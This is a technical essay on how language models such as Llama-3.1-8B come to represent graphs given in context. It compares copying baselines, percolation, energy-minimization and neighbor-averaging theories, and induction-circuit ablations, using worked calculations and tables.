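With 16 words and 16 tokens of context, the one-shot copier scores 0.64 and the two-shot copier 0.26. At the fitted break for the 16-word grid, they score 0.81 and 0.48. The scores depend almost entirely on the ratio of context length $\ell$ to number of words $n$, because $p_1$ is close to $1-e^{-\ell/n}$ for all but the smallest graphs. A ring of 50 words therefore gives the same scores, 0.64 and 0.26, after 50 tokens.

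Neither copier matches Llama's accuracy on a ring of 50 words or a grid of 25. Llama generally does worse than both on honeycombs of four sizes. Park and colleagues take the mismatch as a sign that the model uses a more interesting mechanism than copying.

A score above the one-shot curve would be evidence that a model does more than copy. A model that had inferred that the words form a grid could sometimes name a neighbor of a word it was seeing for the first time, because the surrounding words would determine its position. Returning to the preceding word would also beat the curve on a walk, so a test would have to exclude that strategy. A score below the curves is within reach of copying alone. It rules out only perfect recall after one or two sightings, which there is no reason to expect from a language model reading an odd string of nouns.

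### A copier that gains confidence

Suppose instead that the model leans on copying more as examples accumulate. Say that after seeing the current word $c$ times before, it puts $c/(c+4)$ of its probability on words that have followed it, and the rest on words outside the graph. After one sighting it would score 0.2, after four 0.5 and after sixteen 0.8. With the same assumption of equally likely words, the three copiers would have these accuracies on a graph of 16 words:

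| Context length in tokens | One-shot copier | Two-shot copier | Gradual copier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 |

The example shows that a copier can stay well below both baselines once it has read about as many tokens as there are words. The 4 in the formula is arbitrary, and the example isn't fitted to Llama.

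The gradual copier also has no threshold, but the shape of its curve depends on the axis. Each row of the table has four times as much context as the one before, so the rows are equally spaced on a logarithmic axis. Accuracy rises by 0.12 over the first interval, then by 0.30 and 0.32, so on that axis the curve has a slow phase and a fast phase, and two straight lines would fit it reasonably well. But the gain per token falls throughout, from about 0.010 to 0.006 and then 0.002, so on a linear axis the same curve rises fastest at the beginning and then levels off.

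Accuracy can also truly accelerate, rising slowly at first even on an ordinary axis, if a model needs several sightings before it copies at all. The two-shot copier, for example, improves fastest when the context has about as many tokens as the graph has words. So a delayed rise on an ordinary axis would be more informative than one on a logarithmic axis, but it would still be compatible with copying.

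The power law doesn't rule out copying either. All three copiers depend on how often each word has occurred, which is $\ell/n$ on average. Doubling the number of words therefore doubles the context they need for a given accuracy, which is a power law with exponent 1.

### Walks are not uniform draws

The assumption that each word is equally likely at every position is reasonable for the ring, where the program picks each pair independently, but wrong for walks on the grid. A walk on the 4 by 4 grid has a one in three chance of returning to the same word after two steps, while the one-shot formula gives only 0.12 for a context of two tokens. The formula therefore underestimates how often a copier would have something to copy early in the context.

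In longer contexts the error changes direction. Averaged over all positions in a long walk, the gap between one occurrence of a word and the next is 16 tokens, the same as for independent draws. Since the walk has more gaps of two tokens, it must also have more very long ones, which occur when it stays in one part of the grid. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* adds that the correlation between positions in a walk decays exponentially, at a rate that depends on the spectral gap, the difference between the two largest eigenvalues of the table of step probabilities. Larger grids have a smaller spectral gap, so a walk's position stays correlated with its starting point for longer and the formula is less suitable.

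*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* uses a better reference, one that needs no assumption about how often words recur. It computes two curves from the actual walks in its 200 trials. One shows the share of positions at which the current word has already been followed by another word at least once, and the other shows the share at which this has happened at least twice. According to the paper, the curves show when copying becomes *possible* and are not upper limits on what a model can learn about the graph.

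The study uses relatively small models, with standard versions of 360 million, 1.7 billion and 3 billion parameters. It compares these with models that grew during training by duplicating some of their layers, and with models that run the same block of layers more than once. The words are common nouns, and the contexts extend to 2,048 tokens for the two smaller sizes and 4,096 for the largest. The horizontal axis is again logarithmic, this time in powers of two. Because the study aims to compare ways of building a model, it does not fit a break or test for a threshold. Its reference curves would still be the right ones for such a test on Llama.

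### The percolation hypothesis

Park and colleagues suggest that the break may be related to bond percolation, a standard problem in physics. The problem starts with unlinked nodes and adds links between them at random. At first, the links form only small clusters. Past a certain density of links, a large connected component appears that contains a sizeable share of all the nodes.

*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) uses the simplest version to model sudden gains in the skills of larger language models. In this version, any two nodes are equally likely to share a link. If nodes have $c$ links on average, the share $\gamma$ of nodes in the largest cluster of a very large graph satisfies

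$$\gamma=1-e^{-c\gamma}$$

The only solution is zero when the average number of links per node, $c$, is at most 1. The share is 0.18 at $c=1.1$ and 0.58 at $c=1.5$. It rises continuously from zero, but its slope changes abruptly at $c=1$, which makes this a second-order transition.

In the graph-tracing experiment, the links would be the pairs of neighbors that the model has seen so far. When a graph is in separate pieces, its lowest-energy components show only which piece each word belongs to. If the representations minimized the energy of the incomplete graph formed by these links, a recognizable grid could therefore appear only once most words belonged to one piece.

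Two of the researchers had already used the idea in *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024), which studies transformers learning a formal language. There, the change happens during training instead of within a context. The paper examines how a measure such as the largest cluster's share of the graph changes with the density of links, and whether the curves for systems of different sizes coincide at the transition after rescaling the horizontal axis by a power of the size.

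Park and colleagues call their analogy to a phase transition loose. Phase transitions are sharp only in very large systems, and their graphs are small enough to blur the result considerably. They add that a proper test of the scaling would need graphs that differ in size by at least a factor of 100. Their rings cover that range, from 10 to 1,000 words, but their largest grid has only about 23 times as many words as their smallest.

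A more basic difficulty with the grid is that percolation describes separate clusters joining up, but a single walk never produces separate clusters. Each step starts where the last one ended, so the links seen so far always form one connected piece, which grows as the walk reaches new words.

Random pairs, as in the ring experiment, do produce separate fragments. But a ring is a poor candidate for percolation, because a few missing links break it into pieces. A large component appears on a very large square grid when half of the links are present, whereas a very large ring needs practically all of them. If each example is one pair, the ring of ten has on average only 74% of its links at the fitted break of 12.86 examples, so accuracy starts to rise quickly before the ring is complete.

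Rings can also help tell the two explanations apart. Bringing the expected number of missing links down to one takes about 22 pairs on a ring of 10 words and about 6,900 on a ring of 1,000, so percolation would give an exponent of about 1.25 over this range, compared with 1 for copying. Large grids are less useful because, if links appeared independently, the context needed to see half of them would also be proportional to the number of words. The shape of the curves could also help, since copying curves rescaled by the size of the graph should look the same for small and large graphs, while a percolation transition should become sharper as the graph grows.

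### Geometry that peaks and degrades

The original experiments suggest that more context improves the arrangement, or at least doesn't worsen it. Lepori and colleagues found exceptions when they looked for the context length with the highest distance correlation, averaged over the last and third-to-last layers. In the results below, the word sequence came at the start of the model's own reply. Lengths are in tokens for the grids and apparently in word pairs for the lines.

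| Model | Line of 16 | Line of 25 | 4 by 4 grid | 5 by 5 grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 1,200 | 1,350 | 350 | 650 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 450 | 500 | 850 | 1,550 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1,300 | 1,500 | 300 | 100 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 150 | 200 | 100 | 800 |

The larger graph of each kind needed a longer context in seven of these eight comparisons, and in six of another eight where the walk or pairs were in the user's message. This agrees with the direction of the power law, but no single exponent fits all the models. The 5 by 5 grid needed eight times as much context as the 4 by 4 grid in OLMo 2 13B, but less than twice as much in the two larger Gemma models. Larger models didn't consistently form the structure with less context.

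When a curve is nearly flat, noise can determine where it peaks, so a peak in the table doesn't necessarily mean that the arrangement got worse afterwards. For Gemma 3 4B on the 5 by 5 grid, the table lists a peak at 100 tokens, but the plotted distance correlation keeps rising. The choice of layers may explain the difference.

OLMo 2 13B shows the clearest case of real deterioration, on the line of sixteen words. The line forms rapidly and then collapses much later in the context. When the pairs were in the user's message, the same model reached its best score after 1,400 pairs instead of 150. Reading that many pairs therefore doesn't inevitably cause the collapse, and the prompt's format seems to affect how long the arrangement lasts.

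These are also the largest models with published curves showing how the geometry changes with context length. Lepori and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, but their main test of those closed models used a single context length of 1,500 tokens or pairs, so it cannot show how performance changes as the context grows.

Park and colleagues propose that the energy of the representations decays as the context grows. The collapse in OLMo 2 13B is a problem for this energy hypothesis as they state it, because the arrangement gets worse while the model continues to receive correct evidence about the same line.

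## Does the model minimize an energy, or average over neighbors?

Park and colleagues hypothesize that the geometry arises because the model, as it reads, internally minimizes the Dirichlet energy to find an arrangement of the words that fits the data. The idea comes from research on in-context learning as implicit optimization. In those studies, a small transformer reads example inputs and outputs of a linear function, then predicts the output for a new input. Johannes von Oswald, Ekin Akyürek and others showed that transformers can do this by gradient descent, the procedure used to train neural networks. Each step changes the solution slightly in the direction that reduces the error on the examples. Park and colleagues take the falling energy in Llama as evidence that something similar happens in a large model trained on ordinary text.

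In July 2025, Yang and colleagues published an alternative explanation, in which attention averages the vectors of neighboring words and the energy falls as a consequence. Yongyi Yang and his co-author Hidenori Tanaka had also worked on the original paper, for which Yang formulated the energy theory and its proofs and Tanaka supervised the project.

### What a falling energy shows

Formally, the hypothesis is that the energy $E(H^{(\ell,t)})$ of the representations $H^{(\ell,t)}$ at layer $\ell$ and context length $t$ decreases as $t$ grows. This describes a measurement, and it would be true of any process that brings neighbors closer together. For example, heat spreading through a metal plate lowers the Dirichlet energy of the temperatures without any search for a minimum.

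The claim that the model minimizes the energy is stronger. The model's steps would have to lower the energy, and something would have to stop the vectors from merging, because the energy reaches its minimum of zero when they are all identical. Yang and colleagues object that the hypothesis doesn't explain why a model would minimize an energy. They add that the energy stays above zero, although a zero-energy arrangement is easy to find. The second objection is weaker against the version in the PCA theorem, which includes lower bounds that keep the energy positive, though these bounds are unexplained.

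Any optimization steps must run up through the layers, because a transformer never revises a vector it has already computed. When *apple* comes up for the fortieth time, Llama-3.1-8B starts again from the same embedding and passes it through 32 layers. A longer context only gives those layers more input to work with. The formal hypothesis, however, concerns context length, along which the model doesn't iterate.

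### One gradient step is an average

Suppose that a layer did perform a step of gradient descent on the energy. The gradient for word $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial h_i}=4\sum_j A_{ij}(h_i-h_j)=4d_i\,(h_i-m_i)$$

where $d_i$ is the number of neighbors of the word and $m_i$ is the average of their vectors. A step of size $\eta$ against the gradient gives

$$h_i\leftarrow(1-s_i)\,h_i+s_i\,m_i,\qquad s_i=4\eta d_i$$

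A small gradient step on the energy moves a word's vector part of the way toward the average of its neighbors' vectors. A layer that averages over neighbors can make exactly the same update, so measurements of the representations alone could not distinguish the two.

The averaging description needs fewer assumptions. Attention already computes weighted averages, so the model doesn't have to represent an energy or search for its minimum. But averaging alone doesn't explain why attention would select a word's neighbors, or how repeated local averages produce the shape of a whole graph. Yang and colleagues address the second question.

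### Convergence over the context

The analysis uses a simplified transformer. Each layer replaces the vector at each position with a weighted average of the vectors up to that position, then applies the same function to each position separately. The text starts with a list of all the words, so that each has occurred at least once, and continues with a random walk.

The theory begins within a single layer. As the context grows, the vectors for different occurrences of a word approach one vector $z_x$, which depends on the word $x$ and no longer on the position. If $v_k$ is the vector at position $k$ and $x_k$ is the word there, then

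$$\lVert v_k-z_{x_k}\rVert\le\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{k}}$$

for some constant $\gamma$. Before the first layer the distance is zero, since every *apple* has the same embedding. Attention then introduces differences, because each *apple* has a different stretch of walk behind it. But the share of the walk that each word takes up settles toward a long-run frequency $\pi_x$, and the deviations shrink roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$, as the error of an opinion poll does with the number of respondents. Between 200 and 1,400 tokens, this factor falls by a factor of about 2.6.

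The argument assumes that attention from a word $x$ goes only to a fixed set of words $f(x)$, with weight divided among them roughly in proportion to how often they have occurred. It also assumes that attention doesn't concentrate on the beginning of the text, so that the first $j$ of $k$ positions receive at most a share $\psi j/k$, for some constant $\psi$. Under these conditions, Yang and colleagues prove that the attention averages converge in the same way, with probability at least 0.999. The new vector for $x$ is the average of the vectors $z_y$ of the words $y$ in $f(x)$, each weighted by its long-run frequency $\pi_y$.

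The whole sequence of vectors can then be replaced, in the analysis, by one vector per word.

Llama's activations don't fully fit this picture. Arditi's plot of individual vectors in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* shows separate clusters for each preceding word even at the end of a 1,400-token walk. If all occurrences of a word were settling on one vector, these clusters should be merging. A previous-token head probably causes the mismatch, because it puts all its weight on a single neighbor however long the context is. The word's mean representation can still settle, because each neighbor precedes the word equally often over a long walk. So the theory may describe the averages that researchers plot better than it describes the vectors the model uses at each position.

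### Convergence over the layers

Yang and colleagues then assume that the attention in every layer is a mixture of four types:

| Type | Where a word's attention goes | Effect on the word's vector |
|---|---|---|
| A | Occurrences of the same word | Preserves it |
| B | Occurrences of its neighbors in the graph | Moves it toward their average |
| O | Occurrences of any word | Adds a vector that is the same for every word |
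| T | The first token of the text | Adds a vector that is the same for every word |

Type T is known as an attention sink. With weights $\rho_A$, $\rho_B$, $\rho_O$ and $\rho_T$ that add up to 1, the attention in a layer changes the vector of word $x$ to

$$z'_x=\rho_A z_x+\rho_B\,\frac{\sum_{y\sim x}\pi_y z_y}{\sum_{y\sim x}\pi_y}+\rho_O\sum_y\pi_y z_y+\rho_T v_1$$

where $y\sim x$ means that $y$ is a neighbor of $x$, and $v_1$ is the vector at the first position. The last two terms are identical for all words, so they cancel in the difference between any two of them. Only attention to the same word and to its neighbors can change the shape of the arrangement.

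A ring of ten words shows what repeated averaging does. All ten are equally frequent, so the frequencies drop out. Take a pattern of values that rises and falls $k$ times on the way around the ring. Averaging the two neighbors of each word multiplies this pattern by $\cos(2\pi k/10)$ without changing its shape. If A and B have a weight of one half each, the layer multiplies it by $\frac12(1+\cos(2\pi k/10))$:

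| Waves around the ring | Factor per layer | Size after 5 layers | Size after 10 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.005 | 0.00002 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pattern with one wave shrinks least. It comes in two versions, a quarter of a wave apart, which together give the coordinates of a circle. If the ten words start with random vectors, every pattern is about equally strong at first. After ten layers, almost all the remaining difference between the words lies on that circle, even though each layer used only the links between individual words.

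On the grid, the words differ in frequency, and the averages give more weight to frequent neighbors. Yang and colleagues express this with a reweighted graph $W$, in which a link has the weight $w_{xy}=A_{xy}\pi_x\pi_y$. With the sums of its rows on the diagonal of $D$, the matrix whose leading eigenvectors survive is

$$M=D^{-1/2}WD^{-1/2}$$

Its first eigenvector corresponds to the same value for every word, which principal component analysis removes. Let $X$ contain the next eigenvectors up to some number $q$, and let $Y$ contain all the rest. Let $V_n^{(L)}$ be the table of each word's latest vector after $L$ layers and $n$ tokens. The main theorem is that, with probability at least 0.99,

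$$\lim_{L\to\infty}\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{\lVert V_n^{(L)}D^{1/2}Y\rVert}{\lVert V_n^{(L)}D^{1/2}X\rVert}=0$$

Given enough context and enough layers, the patterns in $Y$ become negligible compared with those in $X$. This requires each layer to shrink the patterns in $Y$, relative to those in $X$, by at least some fixed proportion.

But leading eigenvectors are not always smooth. The grid, the ring of ten and the honeycomb can all be colored like a checkerboard, so that every link joins a black word to a white one. A pattern of +1 on black and −1 on white is the roughest possible, yet averaging over neighbors only flips its sign. Its eigenvalue is therefore −1, and because the theorem ranks eigenvalues by absolute value, the checkerboard ranks above the smooth patterns that reproduce the grid. Attention to the same word (type A) fixes this by changing the checkerboard's factor to $\rho_A-\rho_B$.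 Smooth patterns need some of this attention, or an equivalent, to rank above the checkerboard.

### What the proof takes for granted

Yang and colleagues take the attention maps as given instead of deriving them from the vectors. This assumes a lot, because attention of type B already depends on the graph. In the simplified model, a word's attention can go to its correct neighbors as soon as the opening list of words ends, before the walk has shown any links. The theory explains how links between pairs of words become a global shape, but not how the model finds those links.

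The main model also omits residual connections, through which each layer adds to a vector instead of replacing it. Yang and colleagues include them in an appendix by adding 1 to $\rho_A$. This slows smoothing, because every vector keeps more of its old value. In the ring of ten, with $\rho_A=\rho_B=0.2$ and the remaining attention on the first token, five layers without residual connections reduce the ratio of the two-wave pattern to the one-wave pattern to a fifth of its initial value. With residual connections, the same reduction takes 21 layers, which is still possible in a 32-layer model. The residual connection also provides the self-weight that damps the checkerboard.

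The theorem takes the limit of infinite context first, then infinite depth. For a fixed number of layers, the averaging errors vanish as the context grows, but the bound on them can grow with each layer. The proof doesn't quantify how close a model with 32 layers and 1,400 tokens of context comes to the limit.

A stricter assumption is that the feed-forward networks can stretch or shrink the patterns in $Y$ by limited factors but can't introduce new ones. Yang and colleagues prove that this holds for invertible linear maps, but the feed-forward networks in Llama are nonlinear, and a nonlinear function can create rough patterns from smooth ones. For example, squaring the values of a one-wave pattern on the ring gives a pattern with two waves.

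According to the appendix, the result extends to several heads working in parallel as long as each head satisfies the conditions. But each head also multiplies the vectors it attends to by its own learned matrices before adding them to the residual stream. If these matrices reverse the sign of the neighbors' average, the head pushes a word away from its neighbors and sharpens rough patterns. Whether attention smooths the representations therefore depends on what the heads have learned to add.

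Yang and colleagues checked the attention assumption on Llama-3.1-8B. On average, more than 72% of the attention weight went to the same word, a neighbor or the first token, counting overlaps once. They left out type O, which would have covered all the attention weight.

The 72% total could arise without any preference for neighbors. On the 4 by 4 grid, a head that spread its attention evenly over the whole walk would put about 28% of it on the same word or its neighbors. If all heads put 61% of their weight on the first token and spread the rest evenly, the total would also be 72%. Yang and colleagues report the three types together, so their measurement doesn't establish how much attention is type B. It also doesn't test whether that attention is divided among neighbors by frequency, as the theorem requires. A previous-token head, for example, fails this requirement but would count as type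 B throughout a walk.

### Why the energy falls but doesn't vanish

The energy on the reweighted graph is a sum of contributions from the eigenvectors of $M$. According to Yang and colleagues, the total falls because the rough patterns, which have the most energy for their size, die out. They attribute its staying above zero to the smooth patterns, which persist or grow. This agrees with their measurements across Llama's layers, where the energy in the smoothest patterns rose as the total fell.

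The simplified model supports only part of this account. Without residual connections, attention shrinks every pattern except the constant one. The one-wave pattern on the ring falls to 0.37 after ten layers, and its energy would eventually vanish too, unless the feed-forward networks enlarged it again. The theorem doesn't exclude this, since it concerns only the ratio between patterns. With residual connections, the one-wave pattern in the example with weights of 0.2 instead grows by 36% in each layer, and even the checkerboard keeps its size. The energy of the raw vectors then rises with depth, but their energy relative to their overall size falls. Yang and colleagues scaled the vectors to the same total size at every layer, so their measurement fits this version of the theory.

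It is also a measurement over depth, while Park and colleagues observed the energy falling at a fixed layer as the context grew. The theory accounts for some of that fall, because the averages get less noisy as word counts settle. But it explains little about the timing, because the weights $\rho_A$ and $\rho_B$ are set for each layer and are the same at every position. Arditi suggests that the theory might explain why the grid appears late better than a single round of neighbor mixing does, given that previous-token heads are active from the start of the text. For the theory to explain this, the weight on neighbors would probably have to increase as the model reads more pairs. Measuring the type B share separately at 50, 200 and 1,400 tokens would test whether it does.

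Another replication casts doubt on whether the energy falls. In the preprint *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B random walks on a ring of 16 words and computed an energy normalized by the spread of the vectors, where a lower value means a better match. The energy was 0.785 at a short context and 0.828 at 1,400 tokens, with an uncertainty of 0.076, so it showed no improvement. Yet the ring became much clearer in the plots, and they describe the geometry and the model's accuracy as moving together.

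Both values are better than the 1.07 expected for a random arrangement. A clear ring can also appear when the energy is high. If the two one-wave patterns held 34% of the variance and all other patterns shared the rest equally, the energy score would be about 0.83, and the two principal components would still show a circle. The ring can therefore become visible without any fall in this energy, which is a problem for the hypothesis that falling energy organizes the words.

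The averaging theory also fits some findings poorly. If each layer smooths the arrangement further, the arrangement should be clearest in the last layer, but Park and colleagues used layer 10 of Llama when they compared the model's ring with the ideal drawing. In OLMo 2 13B, the line that Lepori and colleagues observed collapsed late in the context, although under the theory a longer context should only make the averages more accurate. Both findings would make sense if attention changed its targets or later layers did something other than smoothing, but the theory doesn't include either possibility.

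### Crowded edges

Park and colleagues attributed the crowded edges of the plotted grid to how often the walk visits each word. Yang and colleagues dispute that visit frequency is the fundamental cause and point instead to the eigenvectors of the reweighted graph. But visit frequency determines the weights in that graph, so their account describes how frequency could cause the crowding more than it replaces the earlier explanation. Both explanations predict that the extra distortion would disappear if a different walk visited all words equally often.

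How much distortion the theory predicts depends on a factor in the theorem. The eigenvectors of $M$ describe the table of vectors after multiplication by $D^{1/2}$. To get back to the vectors themselves, one has to divide each word's value by $\sqrt{d_x}$, where $d_x$ is its entry in $D$. Yang and colleagues compared Llama's plot with the eigenvectors of $M$ without this division. On the 4 by 4 grid, it makes a considerable difference. The table gives the left-to-right coordinate of four words in the top left quarter, measured from the center and scaled so that *house* is at 1:

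| Drawing | *house* (edge) | *apple* (corner) | *milk* (inner) | *bird* (edge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral embedding of the plain grid | 1 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Repeated plain averages over neighbors | 1 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Repeated averages weighted by frequency | 1 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| Eigenvector of $M$ | 1 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.37 |

In the eigenvector of $M$, the corners lie far inside the outline, and the gap between *house* and *milk* is only about a third of the gap in the middle of the row. These features make it look like Llama's bulging grid. The frequency-weighted averages, which the theorem implies, give a nearly regular grid. Plain averages, which count every neighbor equally, pull the corners in a little further.

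The crowded edges are therefore poor evidence for the reweighted graph. If Llama's plot is as distorted as the eigenvector of $M$, something must stretch the differences for frequent words, since $\sqrt{d_x}$ is more than twice as large for an inner word as for a corner. That would be closer to the original suggestion that the vectors reflect frequency as well as position. Yang and colleagues compared Llama's plot only by eye, and only with eigenvectors of the original and reweighted graphs. Comparing all four drawings numerically with the measured coordinates would help.

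### A walk with one percent random jumps

Yang and colleagues also used the theory to predict that, if the layers damp rough patterns, a model should tolerate errors in its context as long as the errors are mostly rough. They repeated the walk with a 1% chance at each step of jumping to a random word instead of a neighbor. Then they counted invalid steps among the last 500 tokens, both in the text and in the model's predictions. The text's error rate stayed constant, but the model's errors gradually disappeared as the context grew, until its predictions were effectively 100% valid.

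Simple copying can also pass this test. On the 4 by 4 grid, a jump lands on a word that is not a neighbor about 80% of the time, so 500 tokens contain about four invalid steps. After 1,400 tokens, an inner word such as *milk* has occurred about 117 times. Each of its four neighbors has followed it about 29 times, while any particular wrong word has followed it 0.07 times on average. A copier that predicted the most frequent successor would almost never choose a wrong word. It would also improve in the way Yang and colleagues observed, because early in the text a single jump can be the only example of what follows a word.

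A copier that divided its probability in proportion to how often each word had followed the current one would keep about 0.8% of it on invalid words, however long the context. Yang and colleagues counted invalid steps, which suggests they used one predicted word per position, and that would hide the 0.8%. The full probabilities would show whether Llama suppresses rare successors more strongly than proportional copying does, although a copier that favored common successors could also do this.

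The test is also only loosely connected to the theory. Yang and colleagues describe the jumps as purely high-frequency noise, but on average a jump to a uniformly random word affects smooth and rough patterns equally. On a ring, if 1% of steps are such jumps, the factor of every non-constant pattern is multiplied by 0.99 and the pattern's shape doesn't change. The jumps add mostly rough noise only because some wrong links happen to occur more often than others in a finite text. The theorem also doesn't imply low error rates in the predictions, because the simplified transformer ends with vectors and has no step that turns them into a next word.

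A better test would use cases where copying and smoothing should lead to different predictions. On a large graph, some words will have occurred only once before, followed by a random jump to a word that isn't a neighbor. A model that copies would predict that same word again, while a model that had inferred the word's position from the rest of the walk could predict a real neighbor, even one that had never followed the word.

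## Can attention heads that copy word pairs explain the result?

The averaging theory doesn't explain how attention finds a word's neighbors. But in a random walk, the previous word is always a neighbor of the current one, so a head only has to copy from the previous position to find one. Andy Arditi builds an alternative explanation on this fact in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, from the blog post track of the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. According to Arditi, the model predicts the next word by looking up which words followed earlier occurrences of the current one, and the grid in the plots is a byproduct of the first step of that lookup.

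Park and colleagues had treated copying only as a baseline for accuracy and wrote that it "would not explain the reorganization of representations". Arditi's explanation covers both the accuracy and the geometry of the representations.

### Following a walk without a map

An induction circuit needs two kinds of attention heads, one in an earlier layer than the other. Take this short walk on the 4 by 4 grid:

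*apple bird milk house apple house milk sand box house apple*

A previous-token head copies information about the preceding word into the residual stream at every position. The vectors for *bird*, at position 2, and the second *house*, at position 6, then both contain the information that the preceding word was *apple*.

The induction head is in a later layer. At the last *apple*, it attends to the earlier positions with the trace "after *apple*", which are positions 2 and 6. It copies the words there, *bird* and *house*, which raises their probabilities. Both are valid next words because every word that follows *apple* in a walk is a neighbor of *apple*.

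The circuit does this without representing the grid as a whole, such as the fact that *bird* and *house* are both next to *milk*, or that *apple* is in a corner. When *house* first appears, the circuit has no earlier successor to recall. The second time, it recalls *apple*, which followed the first *house*, but not *milk*, which came just before it and is also a neighbor. Because the circuit stores steps in one direction only, the walk must cross each of the 24 links both ways, 48 steps in all, before the circuit can recall every neighbor. A walk of 1,400 tokens normally includes every step many times, so recall alone can find them all.

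Researchers had already found induction circuits in small attention-only models, where two layers are enough for the whole circuit, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). According to the same overview, the mechanism is more complex in larger models but still retrieves words by matching repeated sequences.

### Switching the heads off

To find induction heads and previous-token heads in Llama-3.1-8B, Arditi used a method from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022). The model reads 32 random tokens and then the same 32 again. At each token of the second half, an induction head should attend 31 positions back, to the token that followed the earlier occurrence. A previous-token head should attend one position back throughout. Arditi averaged each of these two attention weights over 32 such sequences and ranked all 1,024 heads by each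 average.

The ablation sets the outputs of the highest-ranked heads to zero while the model reads walks on the grid. As a control, Arditi removed 32 heads at random, excluding the top 32 of both rankings, and averaged over four such sets. Each accuracy is an average over sixteen walks, one from each starting word. Since uniform guessing scores about 0.20, the last column gives the share of the model's advantage over that score that each ablation removes:

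| Heads set to zero | Accuracy late in the walk | Advantage lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | – |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 | 7% |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 | 43% |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 | 71% |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 | over 43% |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 | 86% |

Two previous-token heads therefore matter much more than 32 random heads. Ransome later removed the top 32 "copy heads" and measured 28% accuracy, which agrees with Arditi's result for previous-token heads.

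Ablating the top induction heads lowers accuracy, but accuracy still rises as the walk continues, whereas ablating the top previous-token heads makes it level off. This fits the order of the circuit, in which induction heads use the traces of preceding words that previous-token heads leave. Weaker induction heads outside the top 32 can still use these traces when the top ones are ablated, but even intact induction heads can't find matches without the traces.

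The two ablations differ more in their effects on the geometry. After Arditi removed the top 32 induction heads, the words' average vectors still formed a grid in the first two principal components. Removing the top 32 previous-token heads destroyed the grid. Arditi's plots contradict Ransome's post, which attributes the loss of the geometry to removing induction heads.

The model can have a recognizable grid and still score only 0.40, so the grid alone is not enough for accurate prediction. The ablation that destroys the grid can't show whether accurate prediction needs it, because the ablation also removes the traces that induction heads use. Even a model that used the grid to predict neighbors might need induction heads, or other heads that score highly on the same test, to turn a word's position in the grid into a next word.

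### Why one round of mixing draws a graph

Arditi proposes that the grid comes from neighbor mixing. If a previous-token head adds the preceding word's vector to the current one, every *apple* in the text contains some *bird* or some *house*. Over a long walk, each neighbor precedes *apple* about equally often, so the average vector for *apple* contains *apple* plus an average of its neighbors. In Arditi's model, each word $i$ starts with a random vector $e_i$ of 4,096 numbers and ends with

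$$\tilde e_i=e_i+\frac{1}{d_i}\sum_{j\sim i}e_j$$

where $d_i$ is the number of neighbors of the word and $j\sim i$ means that $j$ is one of them. This is the step that produced a recognizable grid from random vectors.

The ring of ten fruits and vegetables shows how a single exchange between neighbors is enough to arrange words several steps apart. Random vectors with thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles, and the typical cosine here is only about 0.016. Suppose they are exactly at right angles and have length 1, so that the squared distance between any two words is 2. Mixing adds half of each neighbor's vector to a word's own. *Apple* becomes *apple* plus half of *lettuce* and half of *banana*, while *lettuce* becomes *lettuce* plus half of *apple* and half of *grape*. These two now have components in common, so the squared distance between them falls to 1. *Apple* and *grape*,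 two steps apart, share only half of *lettuce*, and their squared distance is 2.5. Words farther apart share nothing, and their squared distance is 3.

The mixed vectors contain no information about whether two words are three steps apart or five. The circle appears because each word's vector overlaps with those of the next one or two words on either side, and these overlaps link the words in a closed loop. Principal component analysis finds the directions that best summarize all these local similarities.

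For some patterns of values over the words, the formula's averaging over neighbors only multiplies the pattern by a number $\mu$, its eigenvalue. Mixing adds this average to the original, so it multiplies the pattern by $1+\mu$ and its variance by $(1+\mu)^2$. If the starting vectors are at right angles and of equal length, every non-constant pattern has the same variance before mixing. Afterwards, the smoothest patterns have the most variance because their eigenvalues are the largest.

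On the ring of ten, $\mu$ is again $\cos(2\pi k/10)$ for a pattern with $k$ waves. The table gives each pattern's share of the variance among the words, counting both versions of a pattern where there are two. The last column is for a ring shown as random pairs, as in Park and colleagues' experiment:

| Waves around the ring | $1+\mu$ | Before mixing | After mixing, walk | After mixing, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
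| 1 | 1.81 | 22% | 60% | 44% |
| 2 | 1.31 | 22% | 31% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.69 | 22% | 9% | 16% |
| 4 | 0.19 | 22% | 1% | 8% |
| 5 | 0 | 11% | 0% | 3% |

The one-wave patterns, which give the circle's coordinates, rise from 22% to about 60% after one round. The normalized energy falls from 0.22 to 0.09, even though no step explicitly minimizes it.

On the 4 by 4 grid, the calculation is less tidy because the words have different numbers of neighbors. The two components that show the grid account for about 37% of the variance, up from 13%, and the next component accounts for 13%. The normalized energy falls from 0.20 to 0.11. The drawing also has the bulge seen in Llama. If *house* is one unit from the center line, the corner word *apple* is only 0.80 units from that line, and the gap between *house* and *milk* is about half the gap in the middle of their row. A single round of mixing therefore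 crowds the edges more than repeated averaging does in Yang and colleagues' theory.

The calculation also contradicts some critics of the copying explanation, such as Kowalyshyn and colleagues, who expect no coherent graph structure in the residual stream if induction is sufficient. That would be true of a circuit that only looked up successors, but a real induction circuit includes heads that bring neighboring words' vectors together.

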